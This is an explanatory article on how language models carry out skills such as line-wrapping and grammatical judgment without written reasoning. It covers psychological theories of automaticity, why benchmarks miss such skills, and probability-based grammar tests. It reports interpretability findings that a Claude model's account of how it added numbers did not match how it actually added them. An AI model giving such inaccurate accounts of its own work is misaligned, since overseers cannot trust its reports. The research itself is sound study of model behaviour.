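# Automatic competences in language models and how evaluations can detect them

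## What does it mean for a language model to do something automatically?

A language model is a computer program that predicts what is likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models do some things because they are asked to and others without being asked, such as breaking lines. Source code, email archives and court rulings often keep every line below a fixed number of characters. A model that continues such a document has to start a new line in the right place, even though nobody has mentioned the width or asked it to count anything.

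Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, tested the skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company Anthropic released in 2024. They stripped the line breaks out of ordinary prose and put new ones in at a chosen maximum width, using every fifth value from 15 to 150 characters. At a width of 40 the Gettysburg Address opens like this:

```
Four score and seven years ago our
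fathers brought forth on this continent,
```

The upper line has 34 characters, and the next word would have taken it to 42, so the limit is between 34 and 41. The lower line has 40, and even the one-letter word that follows it ("a") would have taken it to 42, so the limit is 40 or 41. At every width in the test, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a high probability to line breaks in the correct places by the third line. Gurnee and colleagues do not establish how closely the model follows the ideal inference. But to predict the breaks, it needs the length of the current line, some estimate of the limit, and the length of a word it has not written yet.

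A model does not need to be large to predict these line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Michaud and colleagues, who sorted the skills of a model with only 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) into clusters and found this skill among the top 400. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* uses the same set-up on openly available models and reports that size alone does not determine whether a model has the skill.

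People writing a birthday card also start a new line when they see they are running out of room, almost without thinking about it, and a psychologist would call that automatic. Whether the word fits a model depends on what happens inside the model and on which of several meanings of "automatic" is meant.

### From text to next-token probabilities

A separate program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, so a language model never receives letters. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers on what Claude models represent internally, gives an example in which the word "crookedly" reaches Claude Sonnet 4.5 in pieces that include "ook" and "edly". A token's number doesn't show how many characters the piece has, so the model has to learn that during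 training.

The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Early on, it holds little besides the token's identity. Later layers add information, partly by drawing on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the state for "our" in the example above can come to include how much of the line the text has used up. After the last layer, a fixed calculation turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

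The same probabilities let a researcher score a sentence that the model did not write. The string probability of a sentence with tokens t₁ to tₙ is the product

P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability that the model gives to a token after the tokens before it. No question enters into this. The model merely reads, and the researcher compares the numbers.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) count this among the main differences from the brain, where activity circulates. They also note that a loop appears only when the model writes, because each new token becomes input for the next pass. Chain of thought uses this loop by having the model write out its reasoning before its answer, so that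 later passes can draw on the intermediate results. A model that answers immediately has only the layers of a single pass to work out the beginning of its answer.

A language model is first trained only to predict text from a very large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Further training turns it into a post-trained model, which follows instructions and answers questions as an assistant. The model learns to break lines in the first stage, because wrapped documents are common in the collection and predicting them well requires placing the breaks correctly. It learns to answer questions about line width largely in the second stage. A base model given such a question may just as well continue with another question. Differences between what a model does and what it can report about its behavior therefore partly reflect differences between the two kinds of training.

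### Competence and performance

Linguists noticed a similar gap between doing and stating long before language models existed. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Fatigue, distraction and memory limits impair performance without changing competence, so someone who loses track of a long sentence has not forgotten English grammar. Chomsky also took most of this knowledge to be tacit, meaning that speakers hear at once that a sentence is wrong but usually cannot state the rule it breaks.

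A language model's test scores also measure performance. A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because something else in the task interfered, and it may answer correctly by using a shortcut that has little to do with that knowledge. Researchers therefore always have to infer competence, and the inference is stronger when several different tests give consistent results. They have one advantage over linguists, which is that they can examine a model's probabilities and hidden states as well as its answers. But Chomsky's notion of competence described an idealized speaker who knows the language perfectly, and a trained network need not contain such a neat body of knowledge. For a model, competence is better defined more loosely, as the capacity to do something reliably across a wide range of inputs.

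However, Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance does not separate automatic from deliberate use. A mathematician's knowledge of a proof technique is also competence, and applying it can take hours of deliberate thought.

### Automaticity in psychology

*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) continued a series of classic experiments on that difference. People memorized one to four characters and then watched for them in twenty rapid frames, each with up to four characters. In one condition, a character that was a target on one trial was never a distractor on another. In the other condition, characters switched roles from trial to trial. When roles switched, performance depended heavily on load, the number of memorized characters multiplied by the number in each frame. When roles were fixed, load made almost no difference, and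 the hardest version of the task was easier than the easiest version with switching roles. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people were using two kinds of process. Controlled search takes attention and compares items one after another, but people can redirect it at will. Automatic detection runs in parallel and needs hardly any attention until a target appears, but it is very hard to suppress.

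The experimenters also tracked how the automatic process formed. Four new participants looked for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they caught rose from just over 50% to about 90%. After some 600 trials, they gradually stopped noticing that they were rehearsing the letters. When the experimenters swapped the two sets after 2,100 trials, performance fell below that of complete beginners, and participants needed about 2,100 more trials to get back to 90%, compared with roughly 900 the first time. Four people is a small sample, but the size of the drop is hard to explain if practice had only made them better at deliberate search, since they could have applied the same skill to the new targets.

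Reading is a more familiar example. In John Ridley Stroop's 1935 task, people see colour words printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in blue. They take much longer to name the ink colour than to name the colour of a plain patch, because they read the word even though they know they should ignore it. The ink colour hardly slows them when they read the words aloud.

Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer argued in 2006 against treating automaticity as a single property, with every process either fast, effortless, unintended and unconscious or none of these. *Automaticity* (Moors, 2016), a later review, defines the features separately and finds that they need not occur together. A process is efficient if it needs little attention, and fast if it needs little time. It is controlled if the person has a goal about it, such as starting or stopping it, and the goal brings about what the person wants.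 Stroop's readers fail at stopping. A process is conscious if the person is conscious of its input, its output and the step from one to the other; otherwise it counts as unconscious. Moors also holds that the features describe the conditions under which a process can run, more than anything intrinsic to it. She recommends specifying which features one means when calling something automatic.

### Which features carry over to a model

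Speed hardly carries over from people to language models as a sign of automaticity, because every token passes through the same layers, whether the model is completing "Four score and seven years" or a line of algebra. The number of tokens a model writes before it answers is a better stand-in for time, and it separates a direct answer from a chain of thought. The layer at which a result appears gives a finer scale. Gurnee and colleagues could read the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku's hidden states after layer one with a linear probe (a simple statistical model trained to read a property from hidden states), while other results take many more layers to emerge. But this measure reflects the order in which a model computes things, which is not quite the same as speed.

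Effort has the same problem as a criterion. A forward pass takes more computation when the preceding text is longer, but at a given position a hard token takes about as much as an easy one, so the amount of computation doesn't show which of the two is automatic. Shiffrin and Schneider's measure applies better to models because it doesn't depend on the amount of computation. They asked whether performance falls when there is more to do at once, which can also be tested in a model. Dehaene and Naccache mention a test of this sort, in which a Claude model had to hold a concept in mind during an arithmetic task and did moderately worse at the arithmetic. A competence that stayed level under such a load would be efficient in Moors's sense, however much computation it used.

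To call a process in a language model "unintentional", we need a substitute for a person's goal, and the obvious one is the instruction in the prompt. If a model keeps track of line width when nobody asks it to, the process does not need an instruction to start. Whether an instruction can stop it is a separate question, closer to what Stroop tested, and a model might well pass one of these tests and fail the other.

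The remaining feature is consciousness. Moors distinguishes what a conscious state is about from what it is like to have it. Studying automaticity in language models doesn't require a view on whether being a language model is like anything, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explicitly takes no position on it. But one can test whether the model, when asked directly, reports the property that its behaviour depends on. Psychologists also use reports as their main evidence of what people are conscious of.

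The conditions of learning may be the closest match. In wrapped text, a word that would overrun the limit goes to the next line in document after document. This consistency resembles the fixed roles under which Shiffrin and Schneider's participants' performance became automatic. The parallel is only suggestive, because their participants began with a deliberate strategy and lost the need for it, and nobody has shown that a model in training goes through a deliberate stage before line breaking becomes routine.

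### Three working criteria

Research on models uses "automatic" in at least three senses, which differ in how much evidence they demand.

Under the most lenient criterion, the no-writing criterion, a model does something automatically if it completes the task without written reasoning. This is easy to check, but many tasks meet it, including some that most people would say take a little thinking. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A model that immediately continues with "8" has written no reasoning, but it first had to work out that the animal is a spider.

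The no-report criterion also requires that the model be unable to report what it used. This is closer to what psychologists mean by "unconscious", but reports can mislead in both directions. A model may fail to name a property it used because the question was badly worded. It may also name the property correctly by working it out only when asked, in which case the answer reveals little about its earlier processing.

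The independence criterion counts a task as automatic if the model can still do it after researchers change the representations that the model can report, so the test does not rely on what the model happens to answer. The Anthropic group finds these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which picks out the J-space, the small part of a model's hidden states that holds concepts the model is disposed to put into words. If they alter the J-space and the model does the task as well as before, the task did not depend on what they altered. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers independence from the J-space as a possible operational definition of automaticity in a model, one that matches human automaticity only in part. The definition is limited by the lens, which, according to the paper, captures such representations approximately and incompletely,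 and finds only concepts that fit into a single token.

A skill can meet a demanding criterion and fail an easier one, as line breaking shows. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued wrapped passages and broke its lines at about the right column without any written reasoning, which satisfies the no-writing criterion. When asked for the line length of one passage, it answered 46. Because it can report the width, the skill fails the no-report criterion on a plain reading. The researchers then altered the J-space so that counts in the forties became counts in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, so the alteration was evidently strong enough to matter, but the line breaks stayed where they were. The result was much the same across eleven passages, so line breaking is automatic by the independence criterion.

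Most likely, the model represents the width in more than one form, and uses one to state the width and another to decide where to break the line. If so, a model's ability to name a property is poor evidence that its answer comes from the representation it used for the task. Anyone applying the no-report criterion then has to specify what the model cannot report, and Moors's division of a process into input, output and the step between them helps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can state the width, but there is reason to doubt that it could describe how it gets from the width to a line break. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic work in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

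An automatic competence is something a model does reliably without written reasoning and, on stricter definitions, without using representations that it can report. Researchers who claim that a model has one should state the criterion they used, for the same reason Moors gives in the case of people.

### Three kinds of contrast

Each of these criteria concerns what happens when something changes, so a single score cannot show that any of them holds. Evaluators therefore use contrast designs, which change one thing and compare the model's behaviour. They can change the text, for example with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. They can keep the text and change the question, for example by asking for the next word of a passage in one prompt and for that word's part of speech in another. Or they can keep both the text and the question and change the processing,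 either with a causal intervention that alters hidden states or with ablation, which removes a component.

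## Why can a standard benchmark miss such a competence?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Developers compare their models on benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and law, and a model could do well or badly on all of them without anyone learning that it breaks lines at the right width. An evaluator has to think of that skill before measuring it. Benchmarks miss such skills because of ordinary decisions about what to test and how to score it, and because outsiders can see only part of what a model computes.

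### Designers pick items that people find hard or valuable

A question that every model answers correctly does not help to rank models, so benchmark designers look for harder questions, mostly judging difficulty by what people struggle with. They also prefer tasks that somebody would pay for, such as fixing a program. Continuing an ordinary web page one token at a time has no use in itself, although it is all that base models are trained to do.

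*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared how well people and models predict the next token. Sixty participants guessed the tokens of a web page one at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, reached 56% on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, roughly five hours of work, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

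Part of the gap between models and people arises because people don't know how the tokenizer splits rare words. When the researchers counted only tokens that are whole words, about 62% of the data, the gap shrank considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points to models' greater store of general knowledge as another confound. For example, knowing the players' names makes it easier to predict the text of a page about a minor football league. So the result is good evidence that models predict web text better than people, but weaker evidence that they have a better grasp of language.

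A single guess also ignores most of the probability distribution. The usual measure of the whole distribution is perplexity, which is 2 to the power L, where L is the average of −log₂ P over the tokens that really came next. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so Shlegeris and colleagues had 54 people compare two tokens at a time, one from the original text and one that a small model, GPT-2 small, had generated. If a person thinks token x is r(x, y) times as likely as token y, then

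P(y) = 1 / Σₓ r(x, y),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including y itself. With only three possible tokens, two of them half as likely as y, the sum is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, so P(y) is ½. The researchers estimated the sum from a sample of tokens. People again did worse than GPT-2 small, but they had to pick from eleven preset answers and some found the scoring confusing, so part of the difference is probably trouble with probabilities.

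People write more coherently than GPT-2, even though they are worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that coherent writing requires finding only one good continuation, whereas prediction requires estimating the probabilities of all the plausible ones. Whether people or GPT-2 look more capable therefore depends on whether a benchmark tests writing or prediction.

### Auxiliary task demands

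Even when a benchmark covers the right skill, its format can keep a model from showing that skill. Developmental psychologists have the same problem with infants. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes experiments in which babies stare longer at objects that float in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. Apparently, babies expect things to fall but drop their toys anyway because they lack the motor control to act on that expectation.

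An auxiliary task demand is a skill that a test requires besides the one it is meant to measure. Suppose a prompt asks which of two sentences is more grammatical, to be answered with "1" or "2". The model has to interpret the question, compare the sentences, match the better one to its number and produce that number in the right place. It doesn't need to do any of this to write grammatical sentences itself. Hu and Frank (2024) write in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that a test with fewer such demands is purer, but not necessarily easier. For example, using bigger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the same sums into word problems changes only the auxiliary demands.

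Hu and Frank tested four skills, each in two versions:

| Skill | More demands | Fewer demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read off the word's probability after the passage |
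| Telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the string probabilities |

In one of the tempting problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The quick answer for the price of the coat is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. In the word test, one passage describes an outdoor breakfast with delicious water and ends with "It almost made up for the lack of", and the target word is "coffee". Hu and Frank measured the probability of the same word after the same passage in both versions of this test, and the only difference was that one version added a question around the passage.

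Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to see whether extra demands hurt small models more than large ones. Comparing percentages would be misleading, because a model near 100% has little room to improve. They therefore converted accuracies to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracted the log odds for the more demanding version from those for the less demanding one. On this scale, a rise from 60% to 80% counts about as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. For word prediction, they compared the log probabilities of the target word directly.

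Larger models had a smaller gap between the versions for digit patterns (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar, though the grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046). For the tempting problems, size had no statistically reliable effect. Hu and Frank also tested ten snapshots of one model, OLMo 7B, from different points in training. The probability of the correct last word levelled off early when they read it directly, but kept rising for longer when they asked the model for the word. Someone who only asked would have concluded that the model learned the skill later than it did.

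These results are limited because Hu and Frank used a single wording for each question, and one family of models, Pythia, showed hardly any shrinking in three of the four tests. Their models are also outdated. Because all of them were base models, the experiment probably overstates how much a plain question lowers a current assistant's performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could state the width of wrapped text when asked. But a short question about a number is an easy case, and many skills are harder to put into words.

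The idea of an auxiliary demand is also open to abuse, because one could excuse any failure by calling some part of the task auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss one such dispute. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat people at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which models did badly without a programming tool. That reply works only if counting is not part of the analogy. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from other parts, which usually requires looking inside the model. The kind of counting also matters,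 since Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a character count whenever it continues wrapped text.

### Comparisons with people

The simplest check is often to remove the demand and see whether performance recovers. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from grammar. In "The keys that the man holds are heavy", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the clause between them, and writers can nest such clauses inside one another. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences better than models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the test sentences without any preparation. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Examples can teach a new skill as well as trigger an existing one,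 but the participants' training could also have done both.

Removing a demand can also confirm that an ability is missing. Firestone describes a study in which Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, but they stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. Firestone rules out eyesight as the explanation, and also the answer options, since people and networks had the same two. He compares the result to the case of Nim, a chimpanzee. Researchers taught Nim sign language in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking, but he never acquired its grammar.

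Millière and Rathkopf think researchers look for such obstacles much too rarely. Researchers ask whether a model that does well used a trick, but they tend to conclude from a poor result that the model lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this second habit auxiliary oversight and count it as a form of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without good reason to think those standards apply.

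The human baseline can also be wrong. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated estimate of human ability. For example, a 2020 presentation put human perplexity in next-token prediction at about 12, much better than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people had only rated how human some sentences sounded. The study's researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of weak models, then extended it far beyond those models to estimate human perplexity.

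### What the final answer leaves out

Most benchmarks count only the answer. In *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on reasoning without written steps, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) call the field's evaluation underdeveloped and note that it, too, typically treats a correct final answer as a proxy for successful reasoning. They also list other available measures, including perplexity and probes of hidden states.

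A model's answer reveals little about the probabilities behind it. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can run some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. One test sentence describes someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few runs, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks", the right answer. With more runs, the gap narrowed, and eventually "glow sticks" became more probable. A score based on the answer alone would be 0 until that point and 1 afterwards, although the probabilities had been moving towards the right answer all along.

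Written reasoning makes answers harder to interpret. According to Li and colleagues, most reasoning models relied on a chain of thought by 2025. If such a model writes a page of working and then answers correctly, the score doesn't show whether it needed the page. Li and colleagues cite work by Kudo and colleagues in which models had already determined the answers to simple subproblems before they began to write, and worked out more complex problems during the writing. Suppressing the chain of thought can understate a model's ability, because some problems need more steps than a single forward pass allows. Comparing a model's scores with reasoning on and off is more informative than either score alone.

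Evaluators could learn more from token probabilities than from text alone, but companies that offer a model only through their own interface often return just the text. In 2024, Hu and Frank had to leave out all such models because their experiments needed token probabilities. Evaluators can estimate the probability of a short answer by asking the same question a hundred times and counting how often each reply comes up, but this doesn't work for whole sentences. A sentence of ten tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, would turn up on average once in ten billion attempts, and a minimal pair requires comparing two such sentences.

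### Asking the model how it did it

Asking a model how it does a task may not reveal the method it uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using a simplified copy of the model built from features, components that often respond to one recognizable thing. Two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also checked the calculation in that conversation and found the same features as before.

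Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters to improve its predictions, which did not require the textbook method. Their tool could have overlooked some carrying, since it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and its simplified copy of the model does not fully match the original.

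Changing the features gives stronger evidence. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960 and its volume number goes up by one each year, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Nobody had asked the model for a sum, so an arithmetic benchmark would not pick up this skill.

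Other models have unusual methods too. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it. A model's method determines which sums it gets wrong. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that four models, which write the answer from left to right, use only the next digit position to predict a carry. In 147 + 255, a model that starts with the hundreds uses the tens digits, 4 and 5. They add up to 9, so it predicts no carry and begins with 3. But 7 + 5 carries into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds, and the answer is 402. A benchmark with few sums of this kind would not reveal the weakness, nor would a model's explanation if it simply recited the textbook method.

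Millière and Rathkopf call the other form of anthropocentric bias mechanistic chauvinism, which would include denying that a model can really add because it adds like this. They judge competence by how general the method is. A giant table of memorized sums would not be competence, because it fails on any sum outside the table. Claude 3.5 Haiku did memorize the sums of single digits, as most people have, but it uses them in reference lists and tables of astronomical measurements as well as in plain arithmetic, which is fairly good evidence of generality. The carrying errors show that a general method can still have gaps.

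### What benchmarks do measure, and when they flatter a model

Standard tests do capture some automatic skills. Perplexity directly measures next-token prediction. BLiMP, a widely used grammar benchmark from 2020, consists of minimal pairs, and a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, without being asked a question. Ordinary question-and-answer tests also depend on automatic skills, because a model that could not follow a sentence would fail nearly all of them.

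Perplexity is based on the average loss over all tokens, so it barely reflects a skill that affects few of them. Suppose one document in twenty has wrapped lines, one token in twelve of such a document is a line break, and a model without the skill loses two bits on each line break. Its average loss rises by 2 / (20 × 12), or about 0.008 bits, which raises a perplexity of 12 to 12.07, a difference nobody would notice. BLiMP avoids this problem by testing one feature at a time, but that works only for features somebody has thought of.

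Benchmarks can also make a model look better than it is. Li and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on mathematical problems with a fixed pattern became very accurate without writing out any steps. Models trained on problems without a fixed pattern failed to generalize, and the researchers concluded that the success came mainly from shortcuts. An evaluator who saw only the high scores could easily have mistaken the shortcut for a general automatic competence.

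Test items can also leak into the training data. BLiMP and the passages that Hu and Frank used for word prediction were public before the training data for any of their models was fully collected. Hu and Frank reply that they were interested in the difference between two versions of a test, and had no strong reason to expect a leak to help one version more. That is debatable, because a model that has memorized a passage will probably gain most from the version with fewer demands, in which it simply continues the passage. But larger models generally memorize more, so such leaks should have widened the gap between the versions as models grew, and Hu and Frank found that it narrowed.

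## Do models know more about grammar than they can state?

Grammar is convenient for comparing what a model does with what it can state, because an evaluator can compare the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences and also ask it which one is correct. The two methods often give different results, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about what the difference means.

### Scoring a minimal pair

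"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" form a minimal pair. The verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is "cabinet", so a model that relied only on neighbouring words would probably favour "is". Linguists call a misleading noun like this an attractor.

The string probability of a sentence is a product of many numbers below 1 and quickly becomes tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead:

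log P(s) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

Both sentences begin with the same five words, which add the same amount to both sums and cancel out. Suppose a model gives the remaining words these probabilities (the numbers are invented, with natural logarithms in brackets):

| Word | Sentence with "are" | Sentence with "is" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| are / is | 0.40 (−0.9) | 0.04 (−3.2) |
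| on | 0.10 (−2.3) | 0.08 (−2.5) |
| the | 0.50 (−0.7) | 0.50 (−0.7) |
| table | 0.05 (−3.0) | 0.05 (−3.0) |
| Sum of logarithms | −6.9 | −9.4 |

The sums differ by 2.5, which makes the sentence with "are" about 12 times as probable, so the model passes the item. It would also have passed with a much smaller difference. Random guessing would pass half the items.

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, has 67 sets of about 1,000 English sentence pairs each. Each set tests one contrast, in areas such as verb agreement and reflexive pronouns. The sentences come from templates, and some describe rather unlikely events. This is less of a problem because both sentences in a pair describe the same event.

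### Asking instead of measuring

Hu and Levy (2023) started the debate about asking models for grammatical judgments with *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They pointed out that a metalinguistic question (a question about language itself) makes an auxiliary demand, because the model also has to report its judgment. Suppose one prompt is "The keys to the cabinet" and another quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next. If the model handled the question perfectly, the probability of "is" would be the same for both prompts, and so would the probability of "are", because the question asks for the prediction the model already makes from the first prompt.

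Hu and Levy compared the two methods on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judge single sentences, and choose the better of two sentences. The last two tasks used the same 735 minimal pairs, about half of them from BLiMP. Each task had three kinds of prompt, each further from plain text prediction than the one before. The simplest put a short question directly before the sentence. The next added an instruction addressed to "a helpful writing assistant". The last presented the sentence first and asked about it afterwards, so more text stood between the sentence and the answer.

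Hu and Levy tested three models from Google's Flan-T5 family, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Reading the probabilities directly gave the best result in nearly every case, and the few exceptions were in the two tasks about words. Models that performed above chance did better when they saw both sentences of a pair than when they judged each one alone. The answers correlated more weakly with the direct measurements as the task and the wording moved further from next-word prediction. They concluded that a model's failure when asked is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammatical generalization.

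They suggested treating string probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to prompts as performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had rejected any such distinction for language models. He argued that a person who makes a slip can correct it with more time, but a network always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so its mistakes directly reflect its competence. The experiment shows that this conclusion is too hasty. The same network ranks the same two sentences differently depending on whether a question surrounds them, so at least one of the rankings must depend on something besides grammar.

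The experiment was narrow. It used three styles of question, gave the models no examples, and left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for them. Hu and Frank's later work on auxiliary task demands found that the gap shrinks in larger models, which suggests that at least part of the 2023 result came from a weakness of small models.

### The dispute over single sentences

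In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) drew a much less favourable conclusion from direct questions. They showed three OpenAI models 80 sentences, one at a time, and asked whether each was grammatically correct in English. In some tasks, the models performed nearly at chance. The models also tended to answer "yes" whatever the sentence, and often changed their answer when asked again. People who took the same test were more accurate and more consistent.

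A bias towards "yes" makes such a score hard to interpret. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 after a grammatical sentence and 0.7 after an ungrammatical one. It would then answer "yes" both times and score 50%, the same as guessing, although its probabilities distinguish the two sentences. An evaluator can remove the bias by comparing the probability of "yes" across the two sentences instead of counting the answers, but that requires a second sentence and access to the probabilities.

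In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) retested the models using minimal pairs and string probabilities, and reported that the models' preferences matched human judgments well. In their view, Dentella's group had blurred the old distinction between producing well-formed sentences and stating the rules behind them. Gary Lupyan, a co-author of the reply, later illustrated this distinction in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025). He writes that his five-year-old uses language very competently but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

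Dentella's group objected in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) that the new test had replaced absolute judgments of single sentences with relative judgments of pairs. People can judge a sentence without seeing a rival version, so in their view a model that needs one already differs from people. They also reasoned that if probability reflected grammaticality, there should be some threshold with mostly grammatical sentences above it and mostly ungrammatical ones below. The best threshold sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for one model and 58% for another, hardly better than the 59% and 56% that the two models had scored when asked.

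The objection is fair when models are compared with people, because anyone who claims that models judge grammar as people do has to give both the same test. But even a test that no person could take can show whether a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

The human judgments used for comparison need the same care. In 2026, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* re-examined a few sentences that critics had used to fault GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The critics had compared the models' answers with linguists' ideal judgments and had not reported what ordinary people thought, even though every sentence either had a structure that people find very hard to process or contained an error that people are known to make.

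### Why probability is not grammaticality

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains an agreement error. The subject is "key", so the verb should be "is", but people often make this error because of the plural noun before the verb, "cabinets", which is called an attractor. They also tend to overlook the error. In reading experiments, an attractor makes people read an ungrammatical sentence faster but doesn't slow them down on a grammatical one. *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* found a similar asymmetry in language models, which were more susceptible to attractors in ungrammatical sentences than in grammatical ones.

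A model that predicts human writing well should give this sentence an appreciable probability, because people make the mistake, but it should give the version with "is" a higher one. Because the faulty sentence is about keys and tables, it may well be more probable than a flawless sentence about something rare, such as "The hinge of the sarcophagus is in the annexe". Chomsky gave a famous example of the reverse problem in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but which nobody would expect to come across.

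Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turn this intuition into a formula. They assume that a writer has a message m in mind and either puts it into words according to the rules of the language (g = 1) or makes an error on the way (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. For a grammatical sentence, nearly all of this sum comes from the message that the sentence expresses. For its ungrammatical partner, most of it comes from messages one error away, and in a good minimal pair the most likely of these is the same message m. If errors have a small probability ε, then approximately

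log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(m),

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c,

where c is roughly constant and covers the different ways in which the error can arise. Subtracting the second line from the first removes log P(m) and leaves −log ε − c, which no longer depends on how likely the message was. This is the reason for using pairs. A single probability mixes the message with the grammar, and the comparison cancels the message.

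Comparing the probabilities of two sentences isolates grammar only if the sentences share a message. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" because people write about a single moon far more often than about several. A model may also assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" because few sentences are about anyone called Cordelia. Using this pair in an evaluation would test the popularity of names along with the grammar of reflexives.

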